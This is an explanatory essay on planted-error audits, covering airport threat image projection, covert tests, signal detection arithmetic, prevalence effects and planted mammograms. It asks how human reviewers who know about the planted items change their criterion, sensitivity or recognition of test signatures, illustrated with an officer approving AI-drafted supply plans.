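# How reviewers adapt once they know planted errors exist

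## What a planted-error audit is and what reviewers can know about it

A planted-error audit tests how well reviewers catch mistakes. An organisation puts deliberate errors into the work a reviewer has to pass or reject, and records which ones the reviewer reports. Most of the evidence comes from airports, which have worked on the method since the 1990s using X-ray images of bombs and guns. The method would fit any job in which one person approves work produced by someone else or by a machine.

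Suppose an officer approves supply plans drafted by an AI system. Each draft specifies how much fuel and water a unit will get, by which road and on what day, and she either signs it or sends it back. Her commander then announces that some drafts will from now on contain deliberate mistakes, that nobody will tell her which ones, and that the staff will count how many she catches. The commander presumably hopes she will read more carefully. She may, but she could also raise her count in ways that don't improve the plans. Which of these ways are open to her depends on what she can find out about the test.

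### Why organisations plant errors

Real (unplanted) errors are rare in most review work, and the ones a reviewer misses usually stay undiscovered. If the officer signs a plan that sends too little water, the unit may borrow from its neighbour without anyone connecting the shortage to her signature. Her superiors can count only the errors she reported, so they can't work out what share she catches. Planting errors lets them measure that share, at least for planted errors, because whoever planted them knows they are there.

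Rarity also affects the reviewer. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection*, prepared for a US Federal Aviation Administration trial of planted bomb images, Cormier and Fobes (1996) described baggage screening as a task in which threats almost never appear. They predicted two consequences even for well-trained screeners. First, screeners stop receiving information about what threats look like, and although people remember visual patterns rather well, they easily forget the procedure for working through a difficult image. Second, nearly every bag that a screener stops turns out to be harmless, and a needless stop tends to have unpleasant consequences for whoever ordered it, so screeners should grow less willing to stop bags over time.

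*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) gives three purposes for planting threats: to make threats less rare (people tend to miss rare things), to give screeners regular feedback, and to monitor how well they perform. The two training purposes can conflict with monitoring. Feedback that teaches screeners what planted threats look like may make their scores a poorer guide to how well they detect real ones.

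### Threat image projection, step by step

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds stored images of weapons or bombs, at random positions, to X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Each screener logs in under a personal identifier. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, report that the software usually adds a threat to 1 to 4% of bag images. The European airport they studied had a target of 2.9%, or about one bag in 35. It used two libraries of roughly 1,000 images each, more than half of them showing bombs, and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

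A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message appears at once. If the software had projected a threat, the screener has found it and must examine the bag again without the added image, because the bag may also contain a real threat. If the software had projected nothing, staff inspect the bag further, by hand or with a test for traces of explosive. A screener who does not react to a projected threat also gets a message. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a time limit, after which the screen shows that a projected image went undetected.

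Much of this is a legal requirement in Europe. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets detailed rules on aviation security, the screener must not get any indication that a threat image is coming, or is already on the screen, until the hit or miss message appears. The message must appear together with the threat image and stay on the screen until the screener clears it. Airports must be able to keep each person's results for at least twelve months.

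A screener should have no way to tell a planted bomb from a real one until after responding, when the screener sees the planted bomb and knows that it was planted. The average screener at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study went through this 345 times in half a year, which is a lot of practice with correctly labelled examples.

The planted images can differ between cabin and hold baggage, which matters for the arithmetic further on. Screeners of cabin baggage see the passengers and their bags, so they would notice an image of a bag that does not exist. The software can therefore only add a threat to the image of a real bag. Screeners of hold baggage often sit somewhere else, so the system can show them a stored image of a whole bag, with or without a bomb.

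### Covert tests

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a prohibited item through an airport checkpoint. The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency in charge of American airport screening, runs such tests with guns and simulated bombs. One TSA office, called Inspection, looked for weak points anywhere in the screening system, including its procedures, while another tested whether officers followed those procedures. In 2018 the TSA began to bring all the testing under Inspection. The detection rates are classified.

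Buser and colleagues describe the routine at their European airport in more detail. The airport recruits auditors and tells them to smuggle an item through security, in a bag or on the body. Its quality-control team notes the type of item, where the auditor placed it, the checkpoint, the time and the expected difficulty. After the attempt, the team discusses the result with the screeners involved, then rates the difficulty again from the recorded X-ray image.

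A covert test is more realistic than TIP. The gun is actually in the bag, so the X-ray image has no join between bag and weapon, and the test can cover hand searches and pat-downs as well as image reading. It also catches a mistake that TIP may encourage. A screener who has only ever seen planted images may decide that a bag is safe as soon as the message shows that nothing was projected, and would then miss the auditor's gun.

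The drawback is that covert tests are few. The study drew on almost 1.2 million TIP events over four years, but fewer than 1,200 covert tests of people reading X-ray images. Each covert test also needs an unfamiliar person at a particular checkpoint at a particular hour, and screeners can notice that person. According to the TSA's page *Covert Testing*, officers adapt and begin to discover the testers' methods consistently, and the testers then start again with harder tests.

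### Counting hits and false alarms

After the announcement, a reviewer may judge plans better, complain more readily, or both. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate these changes. Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 plans, of which 30 contain a planted error and, for now, the other 970 are assumed to be sound.

| | Plan contains an error (30) | Plan is sound (970) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reports an error | 24 hits | 97 false alarms |
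| Officer approves the plan | 6 misses | 873 correct rejections |

The prevalence, the share of all plans that contain an error, is 3%. The reviewer's hit rate for planted errors, the share of them she reports, is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Her false alarm rate, the share of sound plans she reports as faulty, is 97 out of 970, or 10%.

Now imagine that every plan leaves her with some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Faulty plans give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and some sound plans look worse than some faulty ones. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Her criterion is the strength of impression at which she stops signing and starts reporting, in other words how much evidence she demands. Cormier and Fobes give formulas for both, which in the usual modern notation are:

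d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The officer's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Her c, which measures the criterion, is 0.22. A value above zero means she leans towards approving.

After the commander's announcement, she catches 27 of the next 30 planted errors, which raises her hit rate from 80% to 90%. Suppose she also sends back 194 of 970 sound plans, twice as many as before. Then d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, the same as before, and c has dropped to −0.22. She is no better at telling good plans from bad, but she now reports on weaker evidence, which has led to three more hits and 97 more false alarms. If her false alarms had stayed at 97 with the same 90% hit rate, d′ would have risen to 2.56, a real improvement in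 judgement.

Such a change would be unsurprising. In Cormier and Fobes's account of the theory, people set their criterion according to how likely they think an error is and the consequences they expect from each kind of mistake. An announcement about planted errors may well change both.

This is a problem for TIP in cabin baggage, which yields a hit rate and little else. Hofer and Schwaninger point out that the system logs a "non-TIP alarm" both when a screener finds a real gun and when a screener stops a harmless bag by mistake. Buser and colleagues could get only total counts of rejected bags, and many of those bags were rejected because passengers had packed liquids or laptops against the rules. Hold baggage is easier because the stored bags without a bomb are known to be harmless, so they give a proper false alarm rate. The officer's table has the same weakness as the cabin records.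 If one of the 970 "sound" plans contains a real error, the table records a false alarm if she reports it, at least until someone investigates, and a correct rejection if she misses it.

### Three levels of knowledge

Cormier and Fobes expected practice on planted threats to carry over to real ones, because screeners practice at their own workplace and on images identical to those of real threats. This carry-over is called transfer, the extent to which a gain in catching planted errors is also a gain in catching real ones. The argument is reasonable as long as reviewers treat planted and real errors alike. Whether they can treat them differently depends on what they know, and "knowing about the test" can mean at least three things.

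The officer may know only that a programme exists. This is usual under TIP, and the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that it monitored their detection, presumably because a message followed every projected image. The officer can't tell which errors are planted, so any change in how she reviews has to apply to every plan. She may read all of them more carefully. She may look for the kinds of mistake that staff tend to plant, such as wrong fuel quantities, and skim the rest of the page. If her next posting depends on the count, she may try to raise it by sending back anything that looks faintly odd.

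She may also know that a test is under way. To know this, she needs a test cue, which is a sign in the surroundings rather than in the item, such as visitors from headquarters or a batch of drafts that arrives at an unusual hour. She can then read carefully during the test and relax afterward, so her score will reflect only the tested hours. TIP provides few such cues when it runs all day, since an image can appear in any carry-on bag at any time, according to the 2009 copy of *Covert Testing*. Covert tests are easier to notice because someone has to walk up to the checkpoint and take part.

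Finally, the reviewer may know that a particular plan contains a planted error. This requires a signature, a feature that planted errors have and real errors lack, such as a typeface the AI system never uses. She can then report the plan because of the signature, without finding the mistake or even looking for it. In the extreme case, her hit rate for planted errors would reach 100% while her hit rate for real errors stayed the same.

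Designers of TIP have worried most about this last kind of knowledge. The European ban on any advance indication is meant to prevent it, as is the same regulation's requirement that threats appear evenly across the bag and never in a fixed place. Cormier and Fobes wanted planted images to differ from ordinary ones only by the test object inside them, and they planned to ask screeners and supervisors directly whether anything else gave the images away. They also planned a less direct check. The scanner in their trial raised many alarms over innocent bags, which screeners then had to clear, and they meant to insert stored images of such false alarms among the live ones. Neither kind contained a bomb, so if screeners rejected the inserted images more often, the likely reason would be that they had recognised them as inserted.

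## Whether knowing about planted errors makes reviewers more vigilant

As long as the officer can't tell the planted errors from real ones, a change in how she reads may help her catch more real errors too. Her commander hopes she will become more vigilant, but vigilance can mean several different changes, and planted errors don't produce them all equally.

### Three meanings of vigilance

She may lower her criterion, or she may become more sensitive, for instance by checking the fuel figures against the distances on a map. She may also keep up her performance for longer. If she used to catch 80% of errors in her first hour and 60% in her fourth, she might now catch 75% in her fourth. Her staff would notice this only if they recorded results by the hour.

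Psychologists often use "vigilance" for the kind of change that happens over hours. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of grey images that each lasted 0.8 seconds, and responded when one lasted 1.2 seconds. Their detection rate fell as the task went on. Plan review differs because a plan stays on the desk until the officer has decided. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between older vigilance experiments, in which signals came and went, and screening jobs, in which experts study an image until they choose to move on. A decline with brief signals therefore need not occur with X-ray images of bags. European rules let screeners inspect cabin baggage for only 20 minutes at a stretch, but CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for security research, calls the basis for this limit unclear. Buser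 (2023), in *Measuring and maintaining performance in x-ray baggage inspection at security checkpoints*, also says little is known about how screeners' performance develops over time. The experiments closest to planted-error audits mostly concern the criterion and sensitivity.

### The best criterion for a given prevalence

How much evidence should the officer demand? Suppose that approving a faulty plan costs C_M (for a miss), that sending back a sound plan costs C_F (for a false alarm), and that correct decisions cost nothing. After reading a plan, she thinks it contains an error with probability p. Approving it will then cost p × C_M on average, and sending it back will cost (1 − p) × C_F. She should send it back when

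p / (1 − p) > C_F / C_M

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should send back any plan whose odds of containing an error are higher than 1 to 100.

These odds depend on how common errors are and on how the plan looks. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication. The odds after reading equal the odds before reading times L, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a faulty plan makes this impression than a sound plan does. The smallest L at which she should report is therefore

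L* = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × (C_F / C_M)

With the bell curves of signal detection theory, this translates into a criterion and two rates:

c* = ln(L*) / d′

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c*)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c*)

Here Φ undoes the function z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

If 0.1% of plans contain errors, L* is 999/100, or about 10, so an officer with a d′ of 2 should send back only plans that look at least ten times as typical of faulty plans as of sound ones. If 3% of plans contain errors, L* drops to 0.32, and she should send back even a plan that looks up to three times as typical of sound plans as of faulty ones, because errors are so harmful and no longer so rare.

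| | Errors in 0.1% of plans | Errors in 3% of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence demanded, L* | 10 | 0.32 |
| Criterion, c* | 1.15 | −0.56 |
| Hit rate | 44% | 94% |
| False alarm rate | 1.6% | 33% |

Her d′ is 2 in both columns. She catches more than twice the share of errors with no gain in skill.

Suppose that the 0.1% are real errors and that her staff plant enough others to raise the total to 3%. A batch of 100,000 plans then contains 100 real errors. Before the programme, she caught 44 of them and sent back about 1,600 sound plans. She now catches 94 and sends back about 32,000 sound plans. That is roughly 600 more false alarms for each additional real error caught, although the example assumed that a miss is only 100 times as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, the programme has made her reviewing worse. Her old criterion was already the best one for real errors, but she abandoned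 it because she can't tell real errors from planted ones.

So the argument for planting holds only if reviewers demand too much evidence to begin with. This is often plausible. The screeners whom Cormier and Fobes described almost never saw a bomb and suffered for needless stops, so their own interests differed from those of the passengers. An organisation could also try to correct this by changing the rewards, but that may work less well than planting errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* set reward against prevalence and found that prevalence had the stronger effect on how people searched.

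### Why planted and real errors have to look alike

The calculation assumes that the officer can't tell planted errors from real ones. Suppose she can, because the planted ones share a recognizable feature. She reports all 2,900 of them, which leaves 97,100 plans with 100 real errors, a prevalence of 0.1% as before. Her best criterion for these plans is the old one, so she again catches 44 of the real errors, even though her overall hit rate, counting planted errors, would be 98%.

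Planted errors may also fail to help if they differ in kind from the real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes 2007 experiments in which Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues added frequent decoys to a search for rare targets. When people were looking for any tool, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of trials did not help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. Even the benefit within a category may be fragile, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* does not list frequent decoys among the remedies that worked in those experiments.

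Each type of error also has its own prevalence. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items, and their detection rate rose with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. If the staff plant only wrong fuel quantities, wrong dates stay as rare as before, and the officer may keep missing them.

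An abstract on the website of the Behaviorist Book Club describes an experiment in which 18 dogs learned to detect smokeless powder in two rooms, a "training" room and an "operational" one. At first, 90% of the samples in both rooms had the smell. The experimenters then cut this to 10% in the operational room only, and all the dogs became significantly worse at detecting the powder there, even though they still found it often in the training room. Frequent targets apparently helped the dogs only in the room where they had learned to expect them. A reviewer who can tell test hours from ordinary hours might likewise become less vigilant during the ordinary ones.

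### What happens when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background, as a simple imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The miss rate rose despite feedback and a points system meant to keep them careful. A control condition showed that the rise was due to the rarity of the targets rather than the small number people had seen. In later work with realistic X-ray images of bags, Wolfe's group found that people missed 20% of targets when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

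People therefore seem to shift in the direction the formula predicts, but by less. An ideal searcher with a d′ of 2 who missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence would miss about 79% at 1% if the costs stayed the same, while the participants missed 30%. The size of the gap depends on their d′, but it suggests that the jump from 44% to 94% in the officer's example is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

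In easy searches, people miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do it too fast. Chen and Howe report that letting people correct their answers eliminates the problem in some simple tasks but not in harder ones. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reprints the abstract of an experiment that tested the haste explanation by putting a target in 98% of bags. People raised more false alarms, as a lower criterion for answering "present" predicts, but they did not rush those frequent "present" answers.

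People also search less when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of X-ray screening research, they look directly at fewer objects in each image. Planted errors could therefore bring a better improvement than a change of criterion. If they lead the officer to read the second page of each plan, she will have more evidence to judge from, and her d′ may rise.

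Researchers have tried to exploit this with bursts of common targets. Chen and Howe describe the first such experiment, run by Wolfe's group in 2007. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. Ten blocks of 40 images were spread among these. Half the images in each block contained a target, and people were told whether they had been right. With the bursts, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ hardly changed.

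Trained workers did somewhat better. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 American screeners, who also found more threats when threats were common. After a block with threats in half the bags and feedback on each bag, they performed better on a block with rare threats and were more willing to report them. Chen and Howe note that sensitivity (d′) rose in this study and in a similar one with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. They suggest that such bursts improve sensitivity only for the kinds of image where rarity had reduced it.

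In these experiments every target was artificial, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. The burst studies come closer to a planted-error audit than the others because the gain appeared on targets outside the bursts. They still don't show what people do at work after someone tells them that a few of the errors are planted.

### Planted cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the question in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms to its routine work, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each added case carried a fictitious name and went to one of 14 radiologists, who learned it was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it.

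The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the cases showed cancer. They missed 12%. Their false alarm rate was 27%, compared with 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

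These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a c of 0.16 and −0.28. The radiologists seem to have become both readier to report and somewhat better at telling the cases apart. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since no patient's treatment depended on the answer in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues reply that this should, if anything, have made people less careful there. The size of the miss rate is less informative. Wolfe told WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, that nobody should take the 30% as a measure of the radiologists' ability, because the set contained many difficult cases.

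All 14 radiologists had consented in writing to take part, so they presumably knew that planted cases might come, but none reported recognising one. Knowing this did not raise their performance to the level they later showed in the laboratory. It may still have helped a little, but the study had no comparison group of radiologists who knew nothing about the planted cases. It also did not measure whether the radiologists caught more real cancers during those nine months. Evans and colleagues proposed the method as a way to audit radiologists, and in an audit it helps if planted cases are too rare to change behaviour. An organisation that wants to change behaviour probably needs to plant cases more often.

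### Telling people that targets are planted

Chen and Howe tested a much larger share of planted targets. They started from the practice in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. They proposed having only one person read each image and using the saved time for planted images that always contained a target. This raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44% without adding work. They told participants at the start that there would be planted targets and that only these would bring feedback, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The planted targets looked identical to the others.

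The study is unusually relevant because it calculated hit rates and false alarm rates only from images that were not planted additions, so a gain could not come from the planted images themselves. The remaining images were also artificial, but they stood in for real ones.

In the first experiment, participants looked for a faint, rotated letter T on a noisy background while ignoring similar-looking Ls. The estimated odds were about nine to one that the planted targets had raised the hit rate over double reading and six to one that they had raised the false alarm rate, but only about three to one that they had improved d′. Participants also searched longer before deciding that an image contained no target, 22.8 seconds on average instead of 13.5, so at least some of them were looking harder.

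The second experiment used blurred discs, a rough imitation of one type of tumour, among sharp-edged discs that stood for harmless lumps. The hit rate probably rose again, with odds of nine to one. This time the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Participants spent no longer on images without a target and were quicker to report a target. Chen and Howe concluded that so many false alarms would be too expensive for a screening service and advised against a clinical trial.

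The comparison was between one reader with planted targets and two readers without them, so the results don't isolate how planted targets affected an individual reader. Almost all the participants were also students with no training in mammography. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that people who know about planted targets can catch more of the targets that weren't planted. They mostly seem to do this by reporting more readily, at least when targets are hard to tell from harmless things, as errors in a supply plan often will be.

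Planted signals have been used for much longer in monitoring, where people watch for events, than in image inspection. A US Navy laboratory published a report on "artificial signals" for monitoring in 1959, and psychologists in the 1960s discussed them as an aid for radar operators and factory inspectors. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, studied a similar practice from lifeguarding. Their participants watched between 8 and 20 grey discs that kept fading in and out, and reported any disc that stayed faint for too long. The probability of such an event was 25% for some groups and 75% for others. A red circle also flashed on the screen occasionally. Half the participants had to report it, while the experimenters told the other half nothing about it.

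The added task narrowed the gap between rare and common events, but only because people missed more of the common ones, not because they caught more of the rare ones. This is unsurprising given the water bottle. A red flash looks nothing like a disc that stays faint, so finding the flash gives people no reason to expect the disc, and reporting the flash takes some effort.

### The part played by feedback

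Under TIP, a message follows every planted threat, and these messages, rather than knowledge of the programme, could change how screeners respond. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, examined the effect of feedback on 803 users of a phone app who judged whether pictures of skin showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, of which either 20% or 50% showed melanoma. After each answer, the app either told users whether they were right or only registered the answer. It did not tell them what percentage of the pictures showed melanoma.

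When people received feedback, a block with common melanomas made them more willing to report melanoma in the next block, and a block with rarer melanomas made them less willing. Without feedback, a block's prevalence had almost no effect on the next block. d′ in the next block changed little in any condition. Frequent targets therefore shifted the criterion only when people learned from feedback that the targets were frequent.

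An announcement might teach the same lesson with less effort than feedback. Wolfe cites earlier studies in which people looked harder when told there was probably something to find. Chen and Howe gave participants both an announcement and feedback, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. If the officer's commander announces planted errors but nobody shows her which ones she missed, she has only the commander's word that errors have become more common, and she may stop believing it after a few hundred sound plans.

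### How far the gain carries over to real errors

A lower criterion and better sensitivity should transfer differently to real errors. An officer who has lowered her criterion will report more of anything that looks wrong to her, including real errors of kinds nobody planted, unless she applies the lower criterion only to the planted kinds. Gains in sensitivity are probably more specific. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment led by the psychologist Arthur Kramer in which 16 young adults practised finding knives in X-ray images of luggage. They improved, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. A lower criterion may therefore transfer more widely, but it also brings false alarms.

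Few organisations could measure transfer directly. Suppose the officer's army wanted to show that an announcement had raised the hit rate for real errors from 44% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase with a conventional significance test, it would need about 150 real errors in plans checked by reviewers who had heard the announcement and another 150 in plans checked by reviewers who hadn't. At one real error per 1,000 plans, that means 300,000 plans, and someone would have to find every real error in them afterwards. Airports can use covert tests as a substitute. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' TIP scores predicted their results in such tests, but this does not show that TIP made anyone better.

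This leaves the case for planting more dependent on inference than its wide use might suggest. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* starts from the two training purposes of TIP, higher prevalence and regular feedback. Its argument is that feedback motivates people and motivated people do better on mental tasks, so TIP could also improve detection. Each step is reasonable, and laboratory results support the prevalence part well, but it still seems right to say only that TIP "could" improve detection.

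Another difficulty is that TIP usually adds threats to only 1 to 4% of bags, whereas the bursts that worked had targets in 50% of images and Chen and Howe's participants saw them in 44%. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's experiment, people still missed 16% of targets at a prevalence of 10%. But real bombs are far rarer than any target in a laboratory. If detection follows the logarithm of frequency, as it did in the phone game, a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 100 would improve detection more than a rise from one in 100 to one in two. A small number of planted threats might then recover much of the detection lost to extreme rarity, at least for the types of threat in the library.

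False alarms limit how far any organisation can take this. If rechecking each plan that the officer wrongly sends back takes ten minutes, the 600 false alarms per additional real error in her example add up to 100 hours of work. An army might accept that for a plan that could leave a unit without water, but an airport couldn't search every third bag by hand.

The effect may also fade. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the influence of a burst wore off within a few dozen trials, which is why they spread their planted targets over the whole task. Among Wolfe's app users, however, the effect was as large in the second half of the following block as in the first, and it did not depend on how long people waited between blocks. But eighty pictures are a short test compared with years at a checkpoint. Over years, the reviewer also gets feedback that most of the plans she sent back on weak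 evidence were sound. In Wolfe's experiment, people who learned from feedback that targets were rare became more reluctant to report them, and a prevalence of 3% is much lower than the 20% they saw.

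## Learning to recognise the planted items

The feedback that makes reviewers more willing to report errors also gives them practice in recognising planted ones. If the officer's staff tell her after each plan whether it contained a planted error, she will probably learn to recognise any feature that only the planted errors share, perhaps without trying to and without being able to name it.

### Where signatures come from

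A signature can be a flaw in how the planted item was made. The AI system always writes "12,000 litres", but the sergeant who alters the figure types "12000 litres". Even if the error he plants is realistic, the missing comma gives it away. X-ray researchers call such flaws artefacts. For example, TIP software may draw a bomb that passes through the heel of a shoe.

Unlikely content or placement can reveal that an error was planted, even if it is otherwise perfectly made. The sergeant might order 40,000 litres of drinking water for a platoon of 30, a mistake the AI system has never come close to making. An X-ray image could show a gun on top of a small purse, where nobody who wanted to hide a gun would put it. Such errors are also easy to find, which is a separate problem. The officer would catch the absurd quantity of water whoever had put it there, but she recognises the error as planted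 only if she concludes from the absurdity that someone planted it. A set of planted errors can therefore be too easy without being recognisable, and either flaw will make her score too high.

Reviewers can learn to recognise even a flawlessly made planted error if it is reused. If three drafts in a month send trucks over the same destroyed bridge, a reviewer will recognise the bridge in a fourth. Screeners can likewise come to recognise a test bag that covert testers carry from checkpoint to checkpoint. On websites that pay people for small tasks such as labelling pictures, workers who pool their answers can identify the check questions that an employer reuses.

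A single screener would need a long time to memorise a TIP library. At the pace Buser and colleagues recorded, 345 planted threats in half a year, a screener would see each image in an evenly used library of 1,000 about once every 17 months, each time in a different bag. But if an airport replaces only a tenth of the library each year, an image can stay in use for ten years, long enough for the screener to see it about seven times. Screeners may also describe memorable images to each other. Familiarity only partly identifies a bomb as planted, though, because a screener who knows the image well should also recognise a real bomb of the same design.

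### How realistic planted threats look

Bassetti, an ethnographer who interviewed and observed airport staff, reported that screeners recognised some TIP images because they looked artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examined how often this could happen, starting with interviews of nine screeners. Five said the software sometimes puts a threat in an impossible position, although four of them mentioned it only when asked. Four screeners complained of threats in places no terrorist would choose. None had noticed any sign outside the image, such as a computer noise or a short delay before a planted threat.

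In the main study, 51 other screeners rated 600 TIP images from 14 X-ray machines at the European airport where they worked. Half the images came from winter and half from summer, because passengers pack differently. After an hour's introduction to the various artefacts, the screeners rated the images on a seven-point scale, with at least 12 people rating each image. The researchers counted a flaw as present if the average rating, rounded to a whole number, was five or more.

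| What the screeners saw | Share of TIP images |
|---|---|
| Threat appears to pass through another object (placement artefact) | 17% |
| Threat lies at an odd angle to the things around it (alignment artefact) | 15% |
| At least one of these artefacts | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% |
| An artefact or an unrealistic scenario | 34% |
| Image looks artificial in general | 14% |

The last figure is lower than the share with artefacts. The screeners answered the general question before the specific ones, so they may have noticed some flaws only once they were looking for them. At work they have little time for each image, so 14% may be closer to what they would notice there. Even this could be too high, because they had just learned what to look for and knew that every image contained a projected threat.

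The ratings could also be too low. Screeners can only report flaws they can name, and the researchers acknowledge that other flaws might affect detection without anyone being aware of them. Colour could well be one. Most screeners have rarely or never seen a real bomb in an X-ray image, so they can't judge whether a projected one has the right colour, but they can still learn what colour projected bombs are. If that colour is wrong, they will get better at finding projected bombs and possibly no better at finding real ones.

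A direct test for a signature would ask screeners to sort a mix of planted and real threats. The raters in this study saw no real threats for comparison, so their answers show how artificial the planted threats looked but don't measure how well the raters could have told the two apart.

Whether a planted threat looked realistic depended largely on where the software had put it. Roughly half the images showed a bag, suitcase or backpack, and only 8% of these had an artefact or an unrealistic scenario. The others showed loose things in a tray, such as shoes, keys and jackets, and 65% of these had at least one of the two problems. A bomb could plausibly be in many positions in a full bag, because the contents overlap in the image and the screener often can't see which object lies on top. In a tray that holds a belt and a laptop, few positions look natural, and a terrorist would be unlikely to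 use the tray at all.

### How much artefacts help screeners

An artefact inflates the score only if it helps screeners find the threat. To measure this, Riz à Porta and colleagues showed the same 600 images to 83 screeners who had not taken part in the rating study. They divided the images into four blocks of 150 and gave each screener one block, along with 450 images of bags or trays without a projected threat. The screeners marked the position of anything suspicious, as they would at work. At least 20 screeners judged each planted threat, so the researchers could calculate how often screeners missed it.

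They then used a path model to try to separate the effect of an artefact from the effects of the threat's orientation, the objects lying over it and the complexity of the bag. A path model is a set of linked regressions in which one feature of an image can affect the miss rate through another feature. Separating the effects mattered because artefacts occur mostly in simple images, where threats are easier to find anyway.

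Misaligned threats were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not, once the model accounted for the rest of the image. Riz à Porta and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People register an object's orientation before they know what it is, so a bomb at an odd angle can catch the eye. But a screener must already have seen the bomb as a separate object to notice that it passes through a shoe, so this artefact doesn't help them find it.

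The effect of misalignment was small. Images with this artefact had an average alignment rating 2.17 points higher than images without it, and each rating point lowered the miss rate by about three percentage points. Removing the artefact from an affected image should therefore raise its miss rate by about 6.5 percentage points. Since only about one image in six was affected, the airport's overall miss rate would rise by 1.1 percentage points, from 11.7% to 12.8%. The model's confidence interval for this rise is roughly 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

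Simple bags and trays distorted the score much more. When the researchers left out low-complexity images, the detection rate was about ten points lower than for all TIP images. Someone who wants to smuggle a bomb will presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the full score probably overstates how many real bombs screeners would catch. This distortion can occur without a signature, since the screeners may have searched every image honestly but had too many easy ones.

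All the images came from one airport and from older machines that show a bag from a single angle, so newer scanners may produce different artefacts. In the simulated task, a quarter of the images contained a threat, far more than screeners see at work. The estimates are also correlational, because the researchers did not straighten misaligned bombs and show them to other screeners. If misaligned bombs differ from the rest in some way that the model leaves out, the 1.1-point estimate may be too high or too low. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest an experiment to check this, which seems feasible because the software that misaligns a bomb could also align it.

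### What an 88% hit rate can hide

Riz à Porta and colleagues also give a simpler argument that artefacts do little harm. Screeners at the airport detected 88% of planted threats. If they had looked only for misalignment, they would have detected about one in six, so they must have found most of the threats another way.

The argument rules out only that screeners rely on alignment artefacts alone, which hardly anyone would suspect. A screener could still report every misaligned bomb on sight and search properly for the others, or use signatures that the raters never mentioned. A little algebra shows that the hit rate by itself can't exclude either possibility.

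Let H be the hit rate for planted threats and s the share of planted threats that screeners recognise by a signature. Suppose they report all the threats they recognise. They have to find the others by real search, and h is the share of these that they find. Then

H = s + (1 − s) × h

and therefore

h = (H − s) / (1 − s)

Screeners with an H of 88% miss 12 of every 100 planted threats, and all 12 must be among those they did not recognise. If they recognised 10, they missed 12 of the other 90, and h is 87%. If they recognised 50, they missed 12 of the other 50, and h is only 76%. Two screeners who both score 88% could therefore differ almost twofold in the share of threats they miss when they have to search.

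The damage therefore ranges from almost none when s is small to a great deal when it is large. The studies give some idea of how large s is likely to be. If screeners had recognised every image that the raters found unrealistic for any reason, s would be 34% and h about 82%. The path model's estimate is even more favourable, with misses rising from 11.7% to 12.8%, which corresponds to an s of about 9%.

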